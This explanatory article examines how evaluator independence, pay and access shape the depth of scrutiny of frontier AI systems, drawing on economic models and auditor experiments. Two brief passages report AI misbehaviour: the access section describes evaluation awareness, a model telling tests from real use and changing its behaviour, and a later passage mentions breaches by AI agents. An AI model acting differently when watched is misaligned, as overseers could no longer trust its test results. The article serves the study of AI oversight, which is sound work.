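# How evaluator incentives and independence affect the depth of scrutiny of AI systems

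## Who evaluates AI systems, and what depth of scrutiny means

AI evaluation means testing AI systems to find out what they can do, how they behave and what harm they could cause. Most of the argument about it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the limit of current ability, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluator might check whether a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, whether it can break into a computer network on its own, or whether its safeguards hold when a user tries to get around them.

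Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model. Customers, investors and regulators also rely on the results, but usually can't check them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) treats AI capability as a credence good, the economics term for something whose quality the buyer can't judge directly. Such a buyer needs to know how thoroughly the tester looked as well as what the tester found. Developers have a large say in how thorough testing is. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier companies largely control what is assessed, who tests, who pays, what becomes public and how the results are interpreted.

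### The evaluators

Internal evaluation, by the developer's own staff, usually comes first. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes two stages. Staff first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as substantial help towards a weapon. If it has, they test whether the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, in which the company assessed its own risks, is a recent product of internal evaluation.

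Insiders know the system best, but they work for the company that wants to sell it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation as a warning. Some Boeing employees acted as the US regulator's representatives when the company certified its own aircraft. In internal surveys, 39% of them reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. These figures don't show how many faults were missed.

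A commissioned evaluator is an outside firm that the developer selects and pays. The consulting company Accenture is a current example. Kalkar and colleagues describe its 2026 partnership with Anthropic as the start of a full-service evaluation practice.

Some nonprofits do similar work without a fee. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). In June 2026, it published a summary of tests it had run on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. METR relies on donations and takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers give it model access and free usage.

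Governments have built their own institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both have tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release, with deeper access than most outsiders get, according to Brundage and colleagues. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up a voluntary framework for government tests of frontier models. A government institute doesn't depend on a developer for its budget, but it answers to its government. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, said the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international talks on evaluation.

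An embedded team consists of outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this arrangement in September 2026. Uninvited outsiders, at the other extreme, test whatever the public can reach. METR occasionally does this too, evaluating released models without the developer's involvement, so the same organisation can belong to more than one category. Uninvited testers, unlike invited ones, can lose their accounts or face legal threats for probing a model. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a workshop where experts called for legal protections.

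### The parts of independence

People often talk about independence as though an evaluator either had it or lacked it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, define an independent evaluation as one whose evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their infrastructure. For the purpose of comparing evaluators it helps to break this into five questions:

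- Who selects the evaluator?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the methods?
- Who controls the conclusions?
- Who controls publication?

The answers can differ within a single evaluation, as METR's work shows. METR is about as independent on pay as an invited evaluator can be, apart from the free usage. It isn't independent on selection, because nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model until the company grants access. Its independence on publication is mixed. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and review confidential evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a right of approval over non-public evidence, according to the summary in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Someone who asked only who paid for that report would call it independent and miss the developers' control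 over the non-public evidence.

The five questions don't cover every influence on an evaluator. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and Kalkar and colleagues cite research on the social and professional ties between evaluators and developers' staff. The two groups often share views on which risks matter, so an evaluator with no financial conflict of interest and the freedom to investigate as it chooses may still overlook the same things as the people it is checking.

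### Measuring depth

Depth of scrutiny means the probability that an evaluation finds a serious fault if the fault exists. Suppose a system has *F* serious faults and an evaluation has probability *d* of finding each one. On average it will find *F* × *d* of them, but observers see only the number found. Three findings could come from a thorough search of a fairly sound system (*F* = 4, *d* = 0.75) or from a cursory search of a bad one (*F* = 60, *d* = 0.05). The number of faults found is therefore a poor guide to depth, and researchers have to use indirect measures.

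Hours and access are the easiest to count. Brundage and colleagues grade access as follows:

| Access | What the evaluator can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs to the system and its outputs |
| Gray-box | A partial view of its workings, such as the reasoning text a model writes before it answers |
| White-box | The model's weights (its learned parameters), architecture and full internal activity |
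| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, company documents, versions of the model without the usual refusals |

Deeper access makes new kinds of test possible. It also guards against evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, describes as a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. If a model can do that, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. But hours and permissions don't guarantee deep scrutiny, because an evaluator may waste them or get much less usable access than it was granted. Brundage and colleagues list obstacles such as very low query rate limits, models that change in the middle of a test, and software bugs that appear only after hours of running.

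Another measure is the range of risks an evaluation covers, which matters because results in one area don't reliably carry over to another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, reports that model performance varied greatly even between different areas of cyber security. But range doesn't measure how thoroughly evaluators tested each area. Automated question sets cover many areas with little effort. Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out dangerous abilities or break the safeguards, examines fewer areas in more depth, though the institute usually tested each red-teaming scenario only once.

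Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. The AI Security Institute tried different prompts and settings, trained models further on particular tasks, broke their safeguards and gave them software tools, but said it still had a long way to go before it could claim to be near the ceiling a motivated attacker might reach. Evaluators can measure how much effort they put into elicitation, but not how far they remain from that ceiling. However, those who tune a model on the same tasks they later use to score it will overstate what it can do. Elicitation also can't uncover a company's weak security or poor decision-making.

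Depth of scrutiny also includes how an evaluator follows up an odd result. The UK institute planned its testing in tiers, starting with automated tests that take a few days. Surprising or worrying results lead to one or two weeks of manual work, and results that are still worrying lead to several weeks of full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps human users. Following up an anomaly is probably the best sign of an evaluator's motivation, since it takes time and may bring unwelcome news. The weakness of the tiered approach is that a false negative in the automated tests leaves no anomaly to follow up, a problem the institute itself named as an open scientific question.

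The share of planted faults that an evaluator finds comes closest to measuring depth directly. Someone who controls the system inserts known flaws and counts how many the evaluator reports. Here *F* is known, so finding six out of ten faults gives an estimate of 0.6 for *d*. The estimate applies to real faults only if the planted ones resemble them, and an evaluator who suspects a test may search harder than usual.

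Faults that others find after an evaluation have the great advantage of being real. They show what the evaluation missed, but only the part that somebody else looked for or ran into. People will find more of them in a widely used product than in an obscure one whose evaluator was just as careless. The evaluator may also have missed nothing, because the system may have changed since the evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

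### Why a raw comparison misleads

Comparing what insiders and outsiders find can't easily show whether independence matters, because evaluators who differ in independence almost always differ in other ways too. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that third-party assessors mostly had public-level access and applied a fraction of the effort of the most sophisticated internal teams. Access to unreleased models rarely began more than a few weeks before launch. If an internal team finds eight serious faults and a nonprofit finds three, the difference could be due entirely to tools and time.

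Outside evaluators could also find more faults than a developer's own staff for reasons that have nothing to do with independence. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessment is particularly valuable for models near or past a danger threshold, and that developers may bring in outsiders for specialised or classified subjects where their own staff lack expertise. Outsiders chosen on that basis would assess riskier models and know more about the risks, so they would find more faults even if they were no more candid than the staff.

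Evaluators also do different jobs. The Forum distinguishes between confirmation, in which outsiders check the developer's own tests, robustness work, in which they apply their own methods, and supplementation, in which they add expertise or extra staff. A reviewer who only reads a test's design can find that it measures the wrong thing but, as the Forum acknowledges, can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the test. Comparing that reviewer with an internal team that ran every test would therefore compare their tasks rather than the effects of their independence.

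Statistical adjustment for access doesn't fully solve this, because access is partly a consequence of independence. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise their future access. If an evaluator publishes something damaging, the developer may give it less to work with next time. A study that compared only evaluators with equal access would leave out this loss. It could still usefully test whether independence changes how hard evaluators look when they have the same tools, but a regulator choosing between real arrangements also needs to know about the lost access.

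Independence from the developer also doesn't give an evaluator the means to examine a system closely. In a 2025 joint exercise by government institutes, Kenyan researchers built tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models. They note that this doesn't establish whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone. But an institute that builds tests without running the models relies on others for the part of the work where most faults would be found.

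### A minimum standard

Evaluators have tried to set a floor under independence and access together. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce hosted its launch in San Diego, as the event page for Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* records. The Forum's standard, AEF-1, is the work of Conrad Stosz and colleagues (2025), with contributions from METR staff according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Adan and colleagues set out its minimum operating conditions:

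- Technical access that allows open-ended queries at the least, and ideally reaches the model's internals.
- Enough computing power to repeat tests and to explore.
- Enough time for a thorough assessment.
- Autonomy over the scope of the evaluation, its methods and the presentation of results.
- Transparency about the methods.

Dave and colleagues note that the standard also covers contingent compensation (pay that depends on the outcome) and recusal (an evaluator with a conflict of interest stepping aside). The condition on time addresses reports that developers demand "razor-thin" turnaround times. Kalkar and colleagues cite the same document for these reports.

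AEF-1 separates questions that the word "independent" tends to blur together. If an evaluation fails one of its conditions, readers have a definite reason to doubt it. Passing is weaker evidence because the conditions cover only what evaluators receive and are free to do. An evaluator could meet them all and still do a lazy job. Adan and colleagues add that the standard assumes evaluators already have enough access to make an assessment, which leaves out anyone the developer never gave access.

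In September 2026, after a series of breaches by AI agents, including the July attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators. California also passed a law under which the state will designate independent verification organisations. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over what the embedded evaluators could publish began almost immediately.

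## What economic theory predicts about an evaluator's effort

AEF-1 doesn't give evaluators a reason to work hard. Economists have studied for decades what makes evaluators work hard in settings such as factory supervision, law courts and credit ratings. In their models, an evaluator weighs what it would gain from finding a fault against the effort of searching and what it would lose by delivering bad news.

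### A small model of effort

The model below is an illustration made for this reference, and its numbers are arbitrary. It has six ingredients:

- *p*, the chance that the system has a serious fault.
- *a*, the evaluator's access, from 0 to 1.
- *e*, its effort. If there is a fault, the evaluator finds it with probability *ae*. Effort costs *ce*²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last.
- *F*, what the evaluator gains by reporting a fault, such as a bounty or public credit. (In the discussion of depth *F* was a number of faults; from here on it is a reward.)
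- *qV*, the chance that reporting loses the client, times the client's value.
- *sL*, the chance that a missed fault surfaces later, times the damage to the evaluator's reputation.

The evaluator's expected payoff is

*U* = *p*[*ae*(*F* − *qV*) − (1 − *ae*)*sL*] − *ce*²/2

Each extra unit of effort raises the chance of finding an existing fault by *a*. A find brings *F* − *qV* and also avoids the expected loss *sL*, so the marginal benefit of effort is *pa*(*F* − *qV* + *sL*). The marginal cost is *ce*. The evaluator does best where the two are equal:

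*e* = *pa*(*F* − *qV* + *sL*)/*c*

The part in brackets, which we can call the net incentive, also determines whether the evaluator reports a fault it has found. Reporting brings *F* − *qV*, while silence brings an expected loss of *sL*. Reporting is therefore better only when *F* − *qV* is greater than −*sL*, which means the net incentive is positive. If it's negative, the evaluator conceals the fault. Since it would conceal anything it found, it has no reason to search, and its optimal effort is zero. Readers of its report see no faults and can't tell whether the evaluator looked.

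With *p* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, three evaluators compare as follows:

| Evaluator | *a* | *F* | *qV* | *sL* | Net incentive | Effort | Chance of finding the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by the developer | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| The same evaluator, paid from a pool | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Bounty hunter | 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.24 | about 0.07 |

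The only difference between the top two rows is that the developer can no longer punish the evaluator by taking its business elsewhere. In the table, this change makes detection almost eight times as likely, with the same staff and access. Economists have tried a similar change on real auditors in field experiments.

The bounty hunter has by far the strongest incentive, but because its access is limited, it is hardly more likely to find the fault than the commissioned evaluator. Greater access makes each hour of work more productive, which also leads the evaluator to work more. The probability of detection is *pa*² times the net incentive, divided by *c*, so halving access cuts that probability to a quarter. With full access, the bounty hunter would find the fault with probability 0.8. The pool-paid evaluator with the bounty hunter's access would find it with probability 0.04. Because incentive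 and access multiply, a reform that improves one may achieve very little if the other is close to zero.

The commissioned evaluator would also go from weak effort to none if the developer became a somewhat more valuable client. For example, if *qV* rose from 2 to 2.4, the net incentive would turn negative. The same firm could therefore report problems with a small client's model but not with a large client's.

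Independence alone doesn't produce effort. Suppose an evaluator gets a flat grant, has no client to lose, gains nothing from finding a fault and never hears about its mistakes. Then *F*, *qV* and *sL* are all zero, and so is its effort. Real evaluators often care about finding faults for its own sake, and one can count that motive as part of *F*, but the model gives no estimate of its size.

For a nonprofit that takes no fee, the value *V* is future access to unreleased models rather than money, and paying evaluators from a pool does nothing to protect that access. If fear of losing access leaves *qV* at 1 in the middle row, detection falls from 0.46 to 0.26. Detection also depends on *p*, the evaluator's own belief about how likely a fault is. An evaluator that shares the developer's confidence and puts *p* at 0.02 would find an existing fault with probability 0.046, however independent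 its funding. The shared outlook that Kalkar and colleagues worry about could weaken scrutiny in this way.

### Collusion between supervisor and supervised

The model assumes that the developer has a hold over the evaluator. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) explains how the party being inspected can gain such a hold even when someone else pays the inspector. Tirole describes an organisation with a principal who wants information, a supervisor who gathers it and an agent who does the work. In his example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and a production engineer inspects a sample and tells the principal how many were faulty.

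If the principal can see every payment inside the organisation, the principal can keep the engineer honest at little cost by paying them a fixed wage. The engineer then gains nothing by lying, and the principal can reduce the worker's pay according to the number of faults.

This stops working once the worker can reward the engineer in secret. The worker gains from a clean report and can share that gain with the engineer, who then under-reports. In Tirole's extreme case, the principal observes only that the pieces arrived. The engineer's reports are then worthless, so the principal wouldn't hire an engineer. Tirole notes that the principal can do better if some later outcome depends on quality, because the principal can then base the engineer's reward on that outcome. For AI, the obvious outcome to use is an incident after release, but this would only work if somebody traced the incident back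 to what a particular evaluator missed.

Tirole expected most hidden rewards to be non-monetary. In AI evaluation, they could be early access, free usage or the prospect of a job. He also argued that long relationships make such bargains easier to keep, and that this helps explain why organisations use consulting firms and move civil servants between posts. By the same logic, rotating AI evaluators would make these bargains harder to keep, but each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems from scratch.

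Tirole drew on the sociologist Crozier's studies of a French tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting agency for evidence that these coalitions exist. Foremen there mostly sided with their employees, and managers found it very hard to get information from the foremen. Because foremen work beside the people they supervise every day, this evidence seems more relevant to embedded teams than to an institute that tests a model from its own offices.

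In Tirole's basic model, the supervisor's effort is fixed and only the report can be false. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added a bargain made before any inspection, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to monitor. This kind of collusion is harder to expose because there is no suppressed finding to leak. They show that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. That condition might hold for an automated test that takes a few days, but it doesn't hold for several weeks of expert red-teaming.

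Tirole's model fits some AI evaluators better than others. In it, the principal hires the supervisor, which resembles a government institute testing a company's AI system. When a developer commissions its own evaluator, the supervised party does the hiring and pays the evaluator openly, whereas Tirole's worker had to hide any payment to the supervisor.

### Paying people to take sides

If neutral supervisors are hard to motivate, a decision-maker could hire partisans instead. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) made the case for this in *Advocates*, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate and extend their model in *Sequential Advocacy*. In the model, a decision-maker wants evidence both for and against a change. Her contracts can make pay depend only on the resulting decision, because she couldn't prove to a third party how hard people searched or what evidence they found.

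Hiring one neutral investigator is a problem because conflicting evidence cancels out. If she finds a strong argument on each side, the decision and her pay are the same as if she had found nothing.

Suppose a search on either side costs the investigator 1 and has a 40% chance of finding evidence, and the decision-maker pays a reward if the decision moves away from the status quo. One search gives a 40% chance of a reward. Searching both sides raises that chance only to 48%, because the decision moves only when exactly one search succeeds (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search therefore adds 8 percentage points, so the reward has to be 12.5 to make it worthwhile. The expected payment is then 6 for work that costs 2.

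The decision-maker could instead assign each side to a different advocate and pay each advocate only when the decision goes her way. Each wins with probability 0.24, so a reward of about 4.2 covers the cost of her search. The decision-maker gets both searches for an expected total payment of 2. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, a second search would not raise the neutral investigator's chance of a reward, so no reward of this kind could get her to do it.

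*Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, extends the argument to contracts that depend on the information people provide as well as on the decision. It again finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

Applied to AI, Dewatripont and Tirole's model suggests letting the developer argue that an AI system is safe and paying somebody else to argue that it isn't. But several of the model's conditions aren't met. Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit in advance to payments based on the outcome, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. For most AI releases, nobody outside the company can do that. The developer is also both an advocate and the decision-maker.

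Timing causes another problem, which Beniers and colleagues study by splitting the search into two periods. If one advocate finds strong evidence early, the other can no longer win outright. She can at best pull the decision back to the status quo, and she will stop searching unless she is rewarded for that too. But a reward for the status quo sometimes goes to advocates who did no work. The decision-maker can save money by having the advocates search one after the other and basing the second one's pay on what the first has found, although this takes longer or leaves each side less time. A critic who sees the developer's safety argument before starting work could target it well, but the very short deadlines that evaluators complain about leave little time for working one after the other.

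Beniers and colleagues also assume that nobody can forge or hide evidence. In an adversarial system, hiding evidence is a less serious problem than forging or exaggerating it. Beniers and colleagues cite a result by Milgrom and Roberts that when parties can conceal what they know, even a naive decision-maker is more likely to get the information if there are several parties with opposed interests. A developer's rival, for example, has a strong reason to publish what the developer leaves out. But opposed interests can also encourage forgery and exaggeration, because an advocate whose pay depends on finding faults has a reason to see them where there are none.

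### False alarms

AI evaluations often produce ambiguous results. A model might do something alarming once in fifty runs, and the cause could be a dangerous tendency or a broken test. The small model can cover this case with one more quantity. Let *r* be the chance that an odd result reflects a real fault, and let *K* be what the evaluator loses if it reports a fault that turns out not to exist. Reporting beats silence when *r* times the net incentive is greater than (1 − *r*)*K*. The evaluator therefore reports anything for which *r* is above

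*K*/(net incentive + *K*)

With *K* = 1, the commissioned evaluator reports a result only if it's at least 77% likely to be real. The pool-paid evaluator's threshold is 30% and the bounty hunter's is 20%. So the incentive that makes an evaluator search harder also makes it report on weaker evidence. If false reports carried no penalty, the bounty hunter would report every result.

The best threshold depends on how much mistakes harm the public. For a fault that could help someone make a biological weapon, investigating four false alarms to catch one real problem may be worthwhile. For minor faults, it would waste reviewers' time, and they might start to ignore the reports. The number of reported faults also becomes even less useful as a measure of depth, since an evaluator can raise it just by being less careful.

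One remedy is to pay only for confirmed findings, which is one way of raising *K*. But if the developer does the confirming, the evaluator depends on it again, because it can reject valid reports to save money or avoid embarrassment. Unless the reward rises with severity, the evaluator also earns more by finding ten shallow faults than by spending the same time on one deep fault.

### Ratings shopping and the limits of reputation

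Commissioned evaluators usually reply that their business depends on their reputation. The *sL* term in the small model represents this concern, and if it's large enough, it outweighs the fear of losing a client. Credit rating agencies, which bond issuers pay to grade the risk of default, made the same argument, but many structured products with the top rating collapsed in 2007 and 2008.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models how this could happen even though the agencies care about their reputations. In the model, an agency announces its fee, examines an investment and shows the issuer the rating it proposes. The issuer pays only if it wants the rating published, and otherwise it can try another agency. An agency's reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly defaults. Some investors understand the agencies' incentives and discount the ratings, while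 others take them at face value.

In this model, reputation protects investors least during booms. More investors are trusting then, so an inflated rating is worth more, and fewer defaults occur to expose it. Agencies also inflate more for issuers who bring large or repeated business. More accurate methods have no clear effect on honesty, because they make an inflated rating both more valuable and more likely to be exposed.

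Bolton and colleagues find that, for a wide range of conditions, a market with two rating agencies works worse than a market with one, because the issuer can pick the better rating. This happens even though two agencies could give investors more information. Picking the better rating can mislead people even when every rater is honest. If each honest evaluator mistakenly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a developer who hires two and publishes only the better result has a 36% chance of a pass. With five evaluators, the chance is 67%. Developers can gain more this way when tests are noisier, and AI test results vary a good deal with prompts, tools and elicitation effort.

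Competition between agencies can sometimes help. In a model where issuers can work to improve what they sell, Bizzotto finds that competing agencies don't fully internalise the return to a reputation for honesty. A single agency therefore gets more effort from issuers when agencies care a lot about their reputations, but competition can get more when they care little. Expanding the pool of AI evaluators as fast as possible could thus help or do harm.

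Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015) show in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* why a sceptical public can't protect itself just by marking down every favourable report. In their model, investors allow for selective disclosure when they set prices, but they don't know which issuers are holding back bad ratings. As a result, ratings become noisier and money goes to the wrong projects. When the market knows that a rating exists, however, the issuer has to disclose it, since silence would look worse. The damage therefore comes from secrecy about which issuers contacted which rating agencies. Such secrecy is common in AI evaluation. Brundage and colleagues report that access to non-public information usually comes through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

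Bolton and colleagues consider three reforms to credit ratings. If the agency is paid before it proposes a rating, it has no reason to inflate the rating, but the issuer can still shop around for the best one. Compulsory disclosure of every rating the issuer requested stops the shopping. Because an agency paid upfront earns the same for careless work, it may have less reason to be diligent, so someone also has to oversee its methods.

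In the small model, an evaluator with a flat upfront fee, no reward for finding faults and no client to lose has only its reputation as a motive. With *sL* at 1.8 and full access, detection is 0.36. But the developer may have replaced the model by the time a fault surfaces. If that makes a miss ten times less likely to come to light, detection falls to 0.036, which is lower than the commissioned evaluator's rate in the table. The upfront fee would also leave the developer free to choose a different evaluator for its next model.

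### A simulated evaluation market

Developers can shop for leaderboard scores as well as for auditors, by submitting many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Dave and colleagues give the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 variants on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Dave and colleagues simulated the whole evaluation market because, they argue, game-theoretic models become intractable with so many kinds of actor and so many feedback loops. The simulation contains six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Either language models or fixed rules determine what the developers, the regulator and the funders do.

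The main experiment is about holdouts, which are test questions that the evaluator keeps secret so that developers can't train for them. In the language-model runs, switching from public to private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three. The private versions weighted skills differently from the public ones, and on those three benchmarks the new weights favoured skills that developers had already built up. Keeping questions secret can therefore make a test harder to game but its scores less useful to buyers.

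The evaluator's pay matters only in a small side comparison, where the evaluator is a company that charges developers for each submission. A developer can submit up to ten versions a round and keep the best score, and paying developers get advance information about how new benchmarks weight different skills. Multiple submissions alone can inflate a score. If ten scores vary independently around the same average in a normal distribution, the best will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, even though the model is no better.

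In the two language-model runs, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008. Market concentration fell in both runs, but it rose on average across 30 rule-based runs. Dave and colleagues don't treat either effect on concentration as established. Two runs are also far too few to estimate the size of any effect.

This comparison shows what might happen when developers can buy extra attempts. It can't show whether a paid evaluator searches less, because the simulated evaluator scores every developer in every round and can't choose its effort or hide findings. Dave and colleagues also left out competing evaluators, evaluators' reputations and the disclosure of conflicts of interest, so the simulation doesn't test Bolton and colleagues' results on competition and reputation. The closest they come to testing scrutiny is an extension they describe but haven't run. In it, a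 developer would promise a level of safety spending, and a regulator would check some rounds later and penalise it for breaking the promise.

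## Experiments on who pays an auditor and what an auditor can see

Unlike a simulation, an experiment can show how real auditors respond to changes in the terms they work under, if researchers assign those terms at random and check the auditors' work against an independent measurement. No published experiment appears to have varied the pay, affiliation or reporting line of people who evaluate AI models. But researchers have run such experiments on pollution auditors and courtroom experts, and others have varied what evaluators of AI models can see.

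### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had been required to submit a yearly audit since 1996, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent the readings to the plant and the regulator.

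On paper, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated the real cost at roughly 40,000 for a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. At those prices, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

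The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
3. They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's own. They called these visits backchecks.
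4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' readings with independent ones in both groups. The auditors under the old system had no warning, and the results didn't affect their pay.

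The figures for airborne particles show how unreliable the old system was. Auditors reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, but 59% of the backchecks were above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would pass without attracting attention:

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
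| New terms | 39% | 14% |

The backchecks under the old system also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please the client would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting narrow compliance cost less than taking and documenting a proper sample. If so, many auditors had no bad findings to suppress because they had never looked. This fits the prediction that an evaluator who would conceal a fault anyway won't spend effort searching for one.

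Under the old system, auditors falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings across all pollutants. The new terms cut that share by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. They also narrowed the average gap between the auditors' readings and the backchecks by nearly 70%. Some false reporting continued, which is consistent with the 39% in the table.

Better auditors might have joined the scheme, which would make the new terms look more effective than they were. Duflo and colleagues could check this because some auditing firms worked under both sets of terms at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Within the same firm, reports under the new terms were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than reports under the old terms. The same comparison for the gap between audit and backcheck readings was less certain (*p* = 0.12) because it used far fewer readings.

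About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the new terms than at the control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants accounted for the reduction. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The estimate also depends on extreme readings at a few control plants. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings are genuine.

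Only the dirtiest plants responded, probably because the regulator was much more likely to take tough action against them. When its inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was only slightly over the limit. By the same reasoning, better AI evaluations would change what developers do only if somebody acts on the results.

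### Why the experiment can't isolate one cause

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. In terms of the small model of effort, random assignment and the central pool removed the fear of losing a client, backchecks made a false report more likely to be caught, and accuracy pay rewarded careful work. All of these changes encourage careful and truthful auditing.

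The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they expected some parts to fail if used alone. Without random assignment, a plant could still shop for a lenient auditor even if somebody else paid. With backchecks alone, auditors would still have reason to keep a reputation for leniency because it wins business. Without checking, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant.

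Two findings hint at the effects of the treatment's separate parts. When the experiment began paying auditors for accuracy, reported pollution in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. The researchers didn't randomise that change, so the estimate depends on assumptions about what the trend would have been without it. They also found tentative signs that a recent backcheck made auditors more accurate at plants still under the old system, where nobody had expected checks. These findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy matter, but they don't show whether changing who pays the auditor would have been enough.

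The experiment also raised the price of an audit to nearly twice the going rate. Duflo and colleagues argue that extra income doesn't explain the results, because a firm working under both sets of terms could have spent the money on all its audits. But the new fee may have covered the cost of doing the job when the old one didn't, so anyone applying the findings to AI can't fully separate the effect of independence from that of budget. The experiment did hold access constant, since auditors in both groups visited the same kinds of plant and used the same procedures.

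### Experts who think they have a side

Pollution auditors had money to gain from a lenient report. Evaluators might also favour a client without calculating what they stand to gain. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues tested for this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), using psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders for the courts.

Researchers offered 118 experts free training in two standard assessment tools if they agreed to return and score case files for pay. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 108 returned a few weeks later. A retired lawyer spoke to them for about 15 minutes, telling half that he represented the prosecution and the other half the defence. The experts all scored the same three main files and earned $100 a file. Only four guessed that the job wasn't real.

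One tool was the PCL-R, a checklist of psychopathic traits that requires a good deal of judgement. On all three main files, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap was smaller on the other tool, the Static-99R, which estimates the risk of reoffending from more standardised items. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports effect sizes of up to *d* = 0.85, a difference of 0.85 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. At that effect size, if the scores were normally distributed, a random prosecution expert would give a higher score than a random defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

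The large disagreements matter most for the courts. The researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, and in 29% of the pairs the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error should produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. Experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders didn't predict the differences. Murrie acknowledges in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert showed bias.

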